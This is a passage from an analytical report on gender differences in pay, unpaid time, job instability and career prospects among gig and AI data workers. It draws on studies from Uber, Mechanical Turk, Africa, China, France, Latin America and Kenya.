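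Speed accounts for a surprisingly large share of the pay gap. Someone who drives 2.2 per cent faster can fit at most about 2.2 per cent more driving into an hour, which should not raise pay by 3.5 per cent. The speed measure probably also captures something that goes with fast driving, such as a better choice of route.

Cook and colleagues found no sign that customer discrimination or a preference for particular hours contributed to the gap. Women also didn't lose out through any extra hourly pay for working longer weeks. Co-author Jonathan Hall was an economist at Uber, so the company had a stake in the result, but it also gave the team far better records than outside researchers usually get.

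Even without discrimination, women and men may not have had the same choices. Cook and colleagues conclude that women give up more to do paid work, because they have more to do outside it. This can lower their hourly pay if they work fewer hours and so gain experience more slowly. A woman who drives 10 hours a week needs a year to gain the practice that a man driving 20 hours a week gains in six months. Until she catches up, she earns less per hour, even if both learn the same amount from each hour of driving.

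### Which causes also apply to data work

| Cause of the Uber gap | Share of the gap | Nearest equivalent in data work |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About a third | Practice at finding and doing tasks, and an approval record that opens up more of them |
| Speed | About half | Time per task under a piece rate |
| Location | About a sixth | None for traffic or unsafe areas, though some vendors' rates vary by location |

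Experience could matter more in data work than in driving. Uber paid new and experienced drivers by the same formula, whereas requesters on Mechanical Turk could reserve tasks for workers with a long record of approved work. But annotators have to learn new guidelines when they join a new project, so practice on the last one may not help much. In the CloudResearch records from Mechanical Turk, experience explained little of the gender gap in advertised pay.

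Working faster raises hourly pay wherever workers earn by the trip or the task, but the reasons men and women differ in speed are not the same on every platform. Cook and colleagues treat driving speed as a preference, while on Mechanical Turk interruptions seem to have caused much of women's slower work.

Of the explanations for the Uber pay gap, location applies least to crowd work. A woman who labels images at home does not lose pay by avoiding dangerous districts at night or getting stuck in traffic. She may still have to wait for work, but the hourly pay measured on Mechanical Turk leaves out time spent searching for tasks, while the Uber figure includes the time between trips. The 7 per cent gap on Uber and the 20 per cent gap on Mechanical Turk are therefore not directly comparable.

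### Five African countries

*Gendered inequalities of platform work in Africa*, a 2025 survey of workers on 18 platforms in five countries, covers microtasks as well as ride-hailing, delivery and professional services. Women earned less than men on average because they worked fewer hours. They were not paid less per task, according to *Same platforms, unequal pay* (2025), the University of Cape Town's summary of the research.

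As on Mechanical Turk, equal pay per task does not rule out a gap in hourly pay. Women there made up for slower work with longer hours. In the African survey, women worked fewer hours, so if they also worked more slowly, that would have reduced their earnings further.

The University of Cape Town links women's shorter hours to unpaid care and expectations about when women should be available. *Gender and Digital Platform Work During Turbulent Times* (Langworthy and van der Meulen Rodgers, 2026) also names care as a limit on women's platform earnings, along with restricted mobility and economic insecurity. But the type of work may explain some of the difference in hours. Men dominated ride-hailing and delivery, while women were more concentrated in microtasks and professional services, which often paid less and offered fewer hours. Some women may therefore work less because they run out of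 tasks, not because they choose to.

Separating these explanations would require comparing women and men within microtasks alone, but the university's summary gives no separate figures for online work. The closest comparison is the survey of Egyptian data workers, in which women also worked fewer hours a week than men but earned about the same per hour.

Women in the African survey were generally better educated than the men but were not paid more for it. Comparing women and men with equal schooling would therefore probably show a wider pay gap than the raw figures do. Women also depended more on platform work, which was often their main or only source of income.

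Women and men reported similar shortcomings in social protection, contracts, management by algorithm and representation. A minority of women also described cancellations, complaints or abuse that they blamed on their gender. These were most off-putting in jobs that involved meeting customers or working late.

China Labour Bulletin's *Women workers in China's gig economy face discrimination, lower pay, unsafe conditions* describes similar testimony from a 2022 study, in which women drivers said that passengers who thought women drove unsafely gave them low ratings and cancelled rides. This does not necessarily conflict with the Uber result. Passengers may behave differently in different countries, and they can be biased against some drivers without measurably lowering women's average pay.

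Brookings' *Women and the gig economy in Africa* argues that surge pricing puts women at a disadvantage, because night driving is dangerous for them and they often look after children at weekends. That is plausible where the danger is greater than in most American cities, but in the Uber data, women's preferences for particular hours did not lower their pay.

By contrast, women earned 24 per cent more than men on average in a 2025 study by Jobtech Alliance, which supports job platforms in Africa. The study, reported by The African Mirror, used data from 78,000 users. Women's retention rate was also 19 per cent higher. They made up 45 per cent of the people earning money on the platforms and 48 per cent of those earning what the study calls "quality income", so female earners were about 13 per cent more likely than male earners to reach that level.

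The two studies may cover different platforms. A sample with few drivers and couriers would leave out many of the jobs in which men work long hours. Retention could also matter. If Jobtech Alliance added up earnings over several months, people who stayed longer would have higher totals even at the same hourly pay. Neither result is a reliable guide to what women earn from microtasks in Africa.

### Chinese platform workers

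In China, women's monthly earnings from platform work were 85 per cent of men's in a survey from April to July 2021, according to Dong, Peng and Liu in *Gender Pay Gap in the Gig Economy*. The survey covered 10,110 people, 41 per cent of them women, in jobs that included delivery, driving, online teaching, livestreaming and programming. The researchers compared this with two other figures for 2021, when women earned 77 per cent as much as men in a report on urban workers by the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin and 66 per cent as much in the Chinese General Social Survey.

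The 85 per cent figure is approximate. Workers reported their income in bands, most of them 2,500 yuan wide, and the researchers converted the average band into yuan as though everyone earned the minimum for their band. Using the middle of each band would give a ratio of about 87 per cent. The paper's regression, which handles the bands properly, implies about 82 per cent before any adjustment. All three figures are higher than those for the wider workforce, so the finding of a narrower gap does not depend on the conversion.

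The smaller gap among platform workers may depend on who was in the sample. The platform workers were 27 on average, and gender pay gaps usually widen as people get older and have children. Waged workers that young might also have had a gap smaller than 23 or 34 per cent. When Dong and colleagues write that the gap has "narrowed", they mean it is smaller than in traditional work. Their survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as more work moves onto platforms.

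Adjusting for education, occupation, region, working time and other characteristics reduced the gap to about 10 per cent. After these adjustments, people who worked 8 to 12 hours a day earned no more per month than people who worked under four. Either the survey measured hours badly or the other characteristics accounted for the effect of hours, so it would be unwise to convert these monthly incomes into hourly pay.

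Differences within occupations accounted for 92 per cent of the raw gap, and differences between occupations for 8 per cent. Few women worked in driving, delivery and programming, but women were not concentrated in the worst-paid jobs. Measured characteristics explained 59 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent in the General Social Survey, and the researchers take this as a sign of less hidden discrimination on platforms. That conclusion is too strong, because the unexplained part also includes the effects of anything else the survey did not measure.

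The study also compares the gap in different working conditions. The table converts its estimates into percentages.

| Working condition | Women's shortfall where it applies | Women's shortfall where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Worker relies on a platform to find customers | 9% | 16% |
| Worker chose the work for its flexible hours or location | 12% | 7% |
| Worker belongs to an offline group in the same occupation | 8% | 14% |

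Dong and colleagues use reliance on a platform as a proxy for control by algorithms. They argue that women's reluctance to accept this control widens the gender income gap, but their estimates suggest that the effect is very small. Women were only 4 percentage points less likely than comparable men to do platform-reliant work, and women who did it earned under 2 per cent more than other women. If women had done this work as often as men, women's average income would have risen by less than 0.1 per cent.

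The flexibility result is more relevant to people who label data at home. Men who chose platform work for its flexibility earned about 8 per cent more than other men, while women who did earned only about 2 per cent more than other women. Women may use flexible hours to fit work around care, while men may use them to work when pay is best. This is a guess, because the survey had no question about how people used their flexibility.

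The results of a second Chinese study seem better for women. *Shifting Motherhood Penalty and Fatherhood Premium in China's Gig Economy*, by Zheng, Qiu and Yang, compared gig workers' incomes before and after they became parents. It found that the income loss associated with motherhood was vanishing, while fathers, who have traditionally earned more after having children, now earned less.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. If, for example, women earn 5,800 yuan a month before and after having a child, while men earn 6,800 before and 6,500 after, motherhood doesn't lower women's pay, but mothers still earn 11 per cent less than fathers. The gap shrinks from 15 per cent only because men earn less. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, the hourly gap was widest among parents.

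### From gig work to AI data work

Gaps between women and men are common in platform work, even where the platform applies the same rules to everyone. Rodríguez-Modroño, Pesole and López-Igual (2022), in *Assessing gender inequality in digital labour platforms in Europe*, used a survey of platform workers in 16 countries and found that women had only slightly worse earnings and conditions than men. Women also did less platform work and were concentrated in tasks associated with women. The size of the gap can vary a good deal for the same people depending on whether it is measured by hourly pay, pay per task or monthly income. Monthly income is the least useful of these for judging a pay rule because it depends so heavily on hours.

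None of these studies provides an estimate for AI data work. Uber's records contain no data workers, the 14 occupational groups in the Chinese survey do not include data annotation, and the African survey combines microtasks with other sectors in its main comparison. Uber also paid drivers for the trips they completed, whereas a requester on Mechanical Turk could reject finished work and keep it without paying. If reviewers reject women's and men's work at different rates, studies of drivers would not show it.

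The larger difference between driving and data work may be in how platforms assign jobs. *When Do Amenity Preferences Generate a Gender Wage Gap?* (2026), a study of gig labour markets, distinguishes two ways a platform can produce a pay gap. It can put a price on job features that women and men value differently, such as flexible hours, or its matching algorithm can steer women and men towards different jobs. Uber trips differ in length and price, but a driver who gets a poor one can expect another trip soon. A data vendor may place one person on an expert project that lasts for months and leave another waiting for basic labelling. A small bias in that decision could reduce a woman's earnings far more than driving 2 per cent slower would.

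## Unstable work, unpaid time and loss of accounts

A woman paid the same hourly rate as a man can still earn less over a month if her project ends sooner, she waits longer for tasks or the platform closes her account. These risks are common in data work. Recent surveys describe them well but rarely compare women with men, so the argument that women face these risks more than men depends largely on evidence about care, pregnancy and working from home.

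### Projects that stop without notice

A vendor recruits people to fill a developer's order, and the order can end at any time. The developer may have enough data, change its plans or find that its model no longer makes the mistakes the workers were correcting. Vendors have a reason to recruit more people than they need. A large pool finishes an order quickly, and when a vendor pays only for tasks or tracked hours, people waiting for work cost it almost nothing.

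Katya, the content marketer whose first Mercor project ended within days, told the journalist Josh Dzieza that she had "no warning, no security, nothing". Her next project had too few tasks, so when managers announced on Slack that more were coming in half an hour, everyone dropped what they were doing to grab some before they ran out. A third project paid $8 an hour less than the first for almost the same work, and she also had to find questions the chatbot could not answer. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for his 2026 report, and nearly all described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. A longer-term risk, according to a Longreads summary of the report, is that each kind of work lasts only until models can imitate it.

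In November 2025, Mercor ended a much larger project for Meta, codenamed Musen. More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Several contractors had recently heard that the work would last until the end of the year. Soon after the project ended, Mercor offered them similar work at $16 an hour, 24 per cent less than the $21 they had earned before. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details it disputed.

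Employees of outsourcing firms have more formal protection, but their jobs can also depend on one client. Sama, a Nairobi firm that did content moderation and AI training work for Meta, planned to lay off 1,108 people after Meta ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Because these workers were employees, Sama issued redundancy notices under Kenyan employment law. Seven months later the firm was closing and blamed lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). No published figures appear to show how many of the people who lost work at Mercor or Sama were women.

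### Hourly pay with unpaid time included

To see what unstable work does to pay, the calculation has to include the hours that earn nothing:

Effective hourly pay = money received ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a woman works three paid hours at $15 an hour and spends two unpaid hours waiting for tasks and taking a qualification test. She receives $45 for five hours, or $9 an hour, which is 40 per cent below the advertised rate.

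The most detailed recent figures on unpaid time come from the Communications Workers of America, a union that organises data workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid when no tasks were available.

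The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at the survey's median pay of $15 an hour. Three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, and 73 per cent of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. They may not be typical, because people who suspect they are underpaid have more reason to calculate their effective pay.

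Qualifying for work takes unpaid time too. In the same survey, 53 per cent said they received no pay for tests and 26 per cent said they received none for training. Unpaid training was more common among independent contractors (56 per cent) than among full-time employees (10 per cent). One person who had worked for several platforms described passing a test and then getting no work.

A fixed amount of unpaid preparation reduces hourly pay most for people who then get little paid work. Suppose two people each spend five unpaid hours qualifying for a project that pays $15 an hour. One gets 45 hours of paid work before the project ends and averages $13.50 an hour, while the other gets 15 hours and averages $11.25. Requiring the same unpaid preparation from everyone could therefore widen the gender pay gap where women get fewer hours, as they did among the Egyptian data workers. It could have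 narrowed the gap on Mechanical Turk, where women worked longer than men.

The American percentages probably overstate how common these problems are. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks, so people with a grievance were more likely to answer. But unpaid time also affects workers outside the United States and outside unions. Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025) describes an assessment of 16 platforms, only four of which ensured that workers earned the minimum wage.

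### Work that earns nothing

Even time spent on a task can go unpaid. A former Outlier worker told the Communications Workers of America that tasks on some projects expired after an hour and then paid nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to provoke a chatbot into making a mistake, and were paid nothing if it didn't make one. A TELUS worker said that pay stopped at the estimated time for the task. If a video with a five-minute estimate took ten minutes to check, a worker on $14 an hour would earn the equivalent of $7 an hour.

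Interruptions cost workers more pay when tasks expire. If a parent has spent 50 minutes on a task that expires after an hour and leaves for 15 minutes to look after a child, all 50 minutes go unpaid. Women on Mechanical Turk abandoned tasks for family reasons more often than men did, but nobody appears to have published expiry rates by gender for the newer platforms.

Workers also lose pay when a reviewer rejects their work. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Chinese platforms often pay only after checking that a task meets their standards, so their workers can spend hours on tasks and receive nothing. Some American workers said nobody told them why their work had failed. A reviewer with no expertise in business marked down answers from one former Outlier worker who was an expert in it. Managers suggested submitting more good work to raise the average instead of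 appealing.

Some workers deliberately hide their unpaid time. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, feared that Mercor would remove him from a project for being slow, so he switched off the monitoring software while he read instructions. If he ran over the time limit, he stopped the timer and finished without pay. A vendor's records would show him as faster and better paid per hour than he was. If women and men hid different amounts of time, a comparison of their pay based on those records would be wrong.

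### Suspended and closed accounts

Deactivation suspends or closes a worker's account, which cuts off access to work on that platform. In the American survey, 31 per cent of respondents had experienced a suspension, and 88 per cent of those received no pay while it lasted. A former Outlier worker logged in to find a notice about breaking the community guidelines, and the support team sent what looked like a template reply. Three months later a manager the worker knew got the account reopened, which led the worker to think an automated system had flagged it by mistake. Another respondent knew of a man who lost access to nearly $1,000 in his account and waited two years for the platform to reinstate him.

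Platforms do have to deal with fraud. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk, said the site withheld its reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. Vendors also sell their data as the work of real people, and Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI. Time pressure may encourage this. A retail expert told Dzieza that her limit for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, and that she then turned to chatbots for help. But when a platform gives no reasons, an honest worker cannot show that it made a mistake.

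Venezuelan workers faced similar risks with fewer alternatives. Posada (2026) argues in *Platform Extractivism* that data platforms took advantage of the country's economic collapse to obtain cheap labour. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the book draws on his research into three platforms, which he began remotely during the pandemic. Most of the evidence therefore predates the boom in expert AI training, though Posada argues that gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers.

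*Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on Posada's interviews with 38 workers, most of them in Venezuela, between February and August 2021. The three platforms in the study slipped in images that the client had already labelled. If a worker's labels didn't match, an algorithm banned them from the task and sometimes closed their whole account. Workers received no explanation and lost any money they had not yet withdrawn. One man, Mario, complained in the morning that the platform had not counted a night's work of seven or eight hours, and by evening he could no longer log in.

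Platform work was the main source of household income for most of these workers and the only source for many. In one family, the parents and three of their four children took turns at two computers. Losing access to a platform could therefore leave a whole household without an income.

### Whether women bear more of the risk

None of this evidence establishes whether women lose more work or put in more unpaid hours than men. The table lists what each source reports by gender.

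| Source | Workers | Results by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Workers of America | 160 in the United States, 2025 | 52% of those who gave their gender were women, but there are no separate results for pay, waiting or suspensions |
| WageIndicator | 57 in Kenya, 2026 | Earnings and job worries for both, average unpaid hours for women only |
| Mushro | 30 in Latin America, 2025 | Women's main complaints, without men's for comparison |
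| Posada | 38 interviewees, mostly in Venezuela, 2021 | Who does the housework, but no rates of suspension or unpaid time |

The Kenyan survey comes closest to comparing women and men. *Life After Meta* (WageIndicator, 2026) gives preliminary results from this voluntary, anonymous survey, run by WageIndicator, a pay research organisation, with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer and men earned 26,107, a raw gap of 16 per cent.

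These averages do not account for hours. When WageIndicator adjusted for hours, 94 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Women's lower monthly income may therefore come from shorter hours, since some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. However, about two in ten men and no women reached the organisation's "Living Tariff", an estimate of what self-employed people need to cover their living costs and the costs of their work. With only 57 responses, a few people's answers could change any of these figures.

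Women in the survey averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The published results include no average for men, only the share (28 per cent) who had spent time on unpaid activities such as finding clients, administration and training, so it is unclear whether women or men did more. Nine in ten women and nine in ten men worried about their future, but Kenyan data workers were losing jobs in large numbers at the time, which could easily have hidden a smaller difference between women and men.

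Mushro, who is affiliated with the data firm Sapien AI, argues that women annotators in Latin America carry a "triple burden" of unpaid care, financial insecurity and unpredictable platform work. The claim is based on an exploratory survey of 30 people found through online communities, partly by snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others they know. The paper gives women's share as 68.8 per cent, which is impossible with 30 people, so the figure must be based on a different number of answers. Almost everyone recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics was a man, so the balance of women and men depended heavily on where Mushro recruited.

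Half of the respondents said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Women most often complained about low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by a shortage of tasks. Several women said they had not experienced discrimination, though care duties could cause them to lose work. Without men's answers, the survey can't show that women fare worse than men.

#### Fixed care hours

Tasks that appear without warning favour people who can start at any moment. Mushro describes María, a mother in Caracas who logs in to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because all the tasks may be gone if she is 15 minutes late. She then keeps checking while she looks after her child and her elderly mother. Some of Posada's interviewees paid $3 to $5 a month to join private groups whose bots sent an alert when a task appeared. Pawloski left her computer on overnight and sometimes started work at 3 a.m.

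Anyone can lose sleep this way, but an alert is little use to someone feeding a baby or collecting a child from school. Since women do more of this care, they probably miss more tasks. Some may try to make up for this by looking more often, as women did in the Egyptian survey. If each check takes women as long as it takes men, they also spend more unpaid time than men. The women in the Kolkata experiment cared little about choosing their hours, but they were deciding whether to accept a job offer, not competing for each task.

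Delays can be as hard to manage as sudden starts. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother whom Dzieza interviewed, was told for five weeks that her Mercor project was about to begin. A parent in that position has to either keep paying for childcare she may not need or give it up and risk being unable to work when the project starts.

#### Pregnancy and sickness

Few data workers are covered when illness stops them from working. Only 23 per cent of respondents in the American survey had health insurance from their employer, and only two of Posada's 38 interviewees had it through their own job or a close relative's. Some subcontractors that supply workers to GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, hire people as contractors without any paid time off, even for sickness.

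Pregnancy adds a loss that male workers do not face. If a contractor who earns $435 a week stops for 12 weeks around the birth, she loses $5,220. Her project may have ended by the time she returns, and she would then have to take more unpaid tests to join another. Many American employees would lose income too, because the United States has no national paid maternity leave. But according to the Communications Workers of America, independent contractors there also lack employees' protection against discrimination, which makes it harder for a pregnant worker to challenge a vendor that drops her.

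The lack of maternity pay clearly disadvantages women. But none of the surveys reports what happened to workers who became pregnant, so it is not known how much income women lose or how many leave data work because they have no maternity pay.

#### Dependence on work at home

Losing an account does the most harm to workers who have nothing to replace it with. Surveys of platform workers suggest that more women than men are in this position. Women are more often limited to working from home, women in Latin America are less likely than men to have an account on a second platform, and women in the five African countries relied more on platform income than men did. A suspension would therefore probably harm the average woman more than the average man, even if platforms suspended both equally often.

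The cost of childcare adds to this dependence. A content rater for TELUS in Pennsylvania works while her daughter plays and naps because she can't afford childcare. An office job at a slightly higher wage would not help her if childcare took up the difference. Men can also be confined to the home, particularly by illness. In the American survey, 34 per cent of respondents had a disability, and several workers said that people with health problems relied on this kind of work.

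Unstable data work also affects women who have no platform account. Most of Posada's interviewees could stay available for tasks because someone else in the household, usually a woman, cooked, cleaned and shopped. When Eduardo was busy, his wife, mother and aunt divided the chores among themselves. Olivia, also a data worker, was online so much that she left most of the housework to her aunt. Comparing the pay of female and male data workers leaves out this unpaid labour.

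## Task content, recognition and routes to better jobs

Data workers on the same hourly rate can have very different jobs. One may write model answers in her own field, learn from reviewers' comments and move on to harder projects, while another sorts violent videos for years. Women on a French microtask platform knew fewer people than men did who could help them into technology jobs, but no study has followed both groups to see who gets better work. Research on disturbing content rarely compares women with men.

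People disagree about what makes work worthwhile, so it helps to compare jobs by things that researchers can observe.

| Feature | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|
| Variety | How many kinds of task a person does in a month |
| Knowledge of the purpose | Whether she knows who the customer is and what the data will train |
| Learning | Whether she gets training and feedback, and does harder tasks over time |
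| Credit | Whether she can describe the work on a CV and get a reference |
| Safety | How often she sees disturbing material, and whether she can refuse it |
| Promotion | Whether she moves into reviewing, management or a better job elsewhere |

Vendors' secrecy about their customers makes it hard for many data workers, both men and women, to describe their work to a future employer. This matters most to people with no other recent job to put on a CV, such as a woman returning to work after raising children.

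### The third shift

The fullest comparison of women's and men's circumstances comes from France. For *Hidden inequalities*, Tubaro, Coville and colleagues (2022) surveyed 908 people in 2018 and 2019, 56 per cent of them women, and interviewed about 70 of the respondents. All worked on FouleFactory, a Paris microtask platform that accepts only French residents. The researchers posted the survey as a paid task, so the respondents were self-selected from the roughly 7,000 people active on the platform each month.

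Women spent 150 minutes a day on domestic and parental chores and men spent 79, a gap of about 70 minutes. More of the women lived with underage children (46 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of the men), and without that difference the gap would have been about 50 minutes. The gap was 97 minutes among parents of one or two children and 165 minutes among parents of three or more, because mothers did more chores with each extra child and fathers did not.

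In *The Second Shift* (1989), Hochschild and Machung used the title phrase for the housework and childcare that employed mothers do after their paid job. Tubaro and colleagues call microtasks a "third shift" for women who already do both. The term fits many of the women in the survey, but 39 per cent had no job outside the platform. Some men, especially fathers, also worked three shifts, though their second was shorter.

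Women and men spent about the same total time on microtasks each week but divided it differently. More women than men logged in at least once a day (56 per cent compared with 44 per cent), so women's sessions were shorter and more frequent. Mothers were more likely than fathers to work during office hours (71 per cent compared with 57 per cent). In interviews, men often described long stretches of microtasks before or after dinner, while women fitted theirs around a job or chores. One woman, an engineer raising three children alone, did tasks in front of the television, in her lunch break and sometimes during office time. She earned 80 to 100 euros a month from several platforms.

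Short sessions can lower hourly pay under a piece rate. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that short sessions also leave women less time to look for better tasks, improve their profiles or ask other workers for advice. This is plausible, but the researchers present it as speculation, and the survey did not measure the time workers spent on those activities.

Women and men also gave different reasons for doing the work. Nearly half of the men cited leisure, compared with 37 per cent of the women, who more often said they needed the money or preferred to work from home. Similar shares of women (12 per cent) and men (11 per cent) said they could only work from home, whereas in the ILO's international survey women were three times as likely as men to give this as their main reason. The French women therefore seem to have been limited more by a lack of time than by having to stay at home.

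### Skills and contacts

To judge whether microtasks could lead to better jobs, Tubaro and colleagues compared the education and skills of the women and men who did them. The workers were about twice as likely as French people of similar age to have a bachelor's degree. Among the workers, 47 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women had at least a bachelor's degree, but men's and women's levels of education did not differ significantly. Women rated their basic digital skills, such as using search engines and spreadsheets, about as highly as men did. But 34 per cent of the men had studied engineering, compared with 7 per cent of the women.

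The researchers used a "position generator", a list of occupations that stands in for a person's whole network, to measure respondents' contacts. Respondents said whether they knew somebody in each of 48 occupations. Eight of these were technology jobs, including software developer, data scientist and computer technician. Each occupation counted once, so a woman who knew four software developers and one web designer scored two.

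Women averaged 1.72 technology contacts, 35 per cent fewer than the men's average of 2.65, so they had fewer contacts who might tell them about a technology job or recommend them for one. Across all 48 occupations, women averaged 14.84 contacts and men 16.08, a difference that was not significant.

Respondents also gave the gender of their contacts, which the researchers summarised in an index:

Index = (same-gender contacts − other-gender contacts) ÷ (same-gender contacts + other-gender contacts)

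The index runs from −1, when all contacts are of the other gender, to +1, when all are of the same gender. In technology jobs, women named 196 women and 542 men, which gives −0.47. Men scored 0.67. Most of this difference comes from the industry's gender makeup, since women held only 23 per cent of digital jobs in France in 2017. Women made up about 26 per cent of the technology contacts that women named and 16 per cent of those that men named. If people in technology are readier to help someone of their own gender, as research on mentoring suggests, women are at a disadvantage both because they know fewer people in the industry and because most of those they do know are men.

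The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to careers. It records whether a respondent knows a software developer but not whether that developer would help, and the comparison does not adjust for field of study. People who train as engineers meet other engineers, so the gap in contacts may largely reflect the gap in engineering degrees. If so, introducing women to people in technology would achieve little unless the women could also get engineering training.

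### Whether microtasks lead to better jobs

Respondents answered the French survey only once, so it can show that women had fewer of the resources that help people advance, but not whether they advanced less. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that no data track microworkers over time.

Tubaro and colleagues cite Gray and Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019), which describes well-educated but underemployed Indian women who used crowd work to update their technical skills and fill gaps in their CVs before trying to return to employment. These accounts do not include how many succeeded. The Kolkata experiment offers some support for this route, because a flexible first job made some women more willing to take a less flexible one, but the second job was also short-term data work.

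AFP's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026) reports that India's government hopes data labelling will bring more women into the workforce. One worker it describes, Chandmani Kerketta, tends crops by day and labels data from home at night. Work like this can add to a woman's income without changing her occupation, so a rise in women labelling data would not be evidence of better careers.

A three-year randomised trial in Nairobi involving the outsourcing firm Sama comes closer to measuring what happens to people later. According to the summary in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, people who received training and a place in Sama's hiring pool had lower unemployment and higher monthly earnings than people who received only the training. This suggests that training helps more when it comes with a route into a job. But the summary does not give separate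 results for women or show whether the higher earnings came from data work or from better jobs afterwards.

Even employees of an outsourcing firm may find no route to promotion. Ranta (2024), in *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*, describes moving from South Africa to Nairobi in 2021 to moderate content for Meta through Sama. While applying, she heard that the company needed a team leader for her language, a role she had held in an earlier job. After she started, she found that people who had been there for years were still in their original posts. Her account does not compare women with men, who may have been just as stuck. The Communications Workers of America also list dead-end jobs among the problems of American data workers.

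Microtask platforms usually have no team leader posts, so workers advance by getting better tasks, moving to an expert project or using the experience to find a job elsewhere. To find out whether women advance in these ways less often than men, researchers would have to follow people who joined with similar skills and record their tasks, pay and outside jobs for several years. Comparing those who started with contacts in the technology industry with those who did not would also show whether such contacts affect advancement.

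### The parallel with women computers

Before machines took over, "computers" were people, many of them women, who did calculations by hand for fields such as astronomy, ballistics and statistics. Tubaro and colleagues argue that microtask platforms treat their workers the way science and industry treated these human computers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Those employers regarded the calculations as routine and the women as low-level staff, even when they had degrees. Official reports left the women out, and the credit went to the scientists they assisted, who were usually men. Employers justified paying women less by saying the work was too dull for men, and claimed it suited women because they were careful and focused. Tubaro and colleagues see the same reasoning behind low pay for microtasks, which people can dismiss as a kind of housework because women do them at home.

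The history is a good reason not to judge a job's difficulty by its status. Microtasks can require skill, despite their reputation for needing little. Transcription and translation require language skills, and some image labelling requires workers to mark individual pixels with specialised software. Workers also have to recognise scams and find the better-paid tasks across several platforms. Employers can't see these skills on a CV that says only "microtasks".

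The parallel does less to explain why microtasks pay badly. Employers knew that the computers they hired were women and could set their wages accordingly. Clients of microtask platforms usually have little or no access to workers' profiles, and the 44 per cent of French respondents who were men also faced low pay and a lack of credit. To show that data work pays badly because women do it, researchers would need to find that, among tasks requiring similar skill, pay falls as the share of women rises.

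The comparison may fit parts of the Indian industry better. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes educated women entering "feminised, low-paid jobs" in data work because the jobs promise flexibility and remote work. But it reports that AI companies push vendors to lower their prices and that vendors compete by cutting labour costs, which would lower men's pay as well.

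### Pride and recognition

Many crowd workers view their work more favourably than this history would suggest. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* surveyed 100 Toloka workers in 16 countries, half of them women. Many expressed pride in their work, and 73 per cent agreed that it had helped them become financially independent. One housewife said that Toloka was her only income and would surely help her become independent one day.

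Most respondents also disagreed that gender affected their results, and one worker called the role of gender "an ideological creation". The average score was 2.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was 2. The paper describes its scale in two contradictory ways, but the workers' comments make it clear that low scores mean disagreement.

These answers are evidence against the idea that crowd workers generally find microtasks demeaning. They are weaker evidence that women and men have equal chances, because a woman can't tell whether men with the same record see better tasks or hear about jobs from friends in technology. The French women couldn't have noticed the gap in contacts either.

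The sample also leaves out many poorer workers. All the respondents knew English and worked on their own computers, and most seemed to be middle class. The researchers say the respondents do not represent crowd workers in the region, and contrast them with low-income women in India, whose husbands often supervised the work and received the money. Culture may explain some of the difference, but so may income and marital status, since 59 per cent of the Latin American and Caribbean respondents were single.

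Respect at home is also different from recognition by an employer. The "professional independence" described in the paper mostly means working without a supervisor, and respondents had little contact with colleagues who might vouch for them. Two-thirds of the women and half of the men wanted more contact with other workers, but only 22 per cent of all respondents had used technology to seek it. Some preferred to keep their distance because they thought other workers cared only about quick money.

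### Disturbing content

Some data workers spend their days looking at violence and sexual abuse. According to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, content moderators train AI systems and review the systems' errors as well as screening posts. BehanBox reports that the growth of generative AI has often increased exposure to extreme content for workers in India. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers also do the labour behind AI sex chatbots.

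*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the human rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. One moderator in Colombia reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a commentary by an Equidem investigator. Equidem found post-traumatic stress disorder, dependence on drugs or alcohol, and sexual harm. The findings also include suicidal thoughts and a failure to deal with sexual harassment at work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* (2025). Meta responded that it requires its contractors to provide on-site support around the clock. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

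Interviews like these show that the harm is serious, but not how common it is. Du and Okolo cite 60 incidents of psychological harm in an Equidem survey of 76 workers. These figures do not show what share of workers were harmed, because one person could report several incidents, and people with bad experiences have more reason to speak to investigators.

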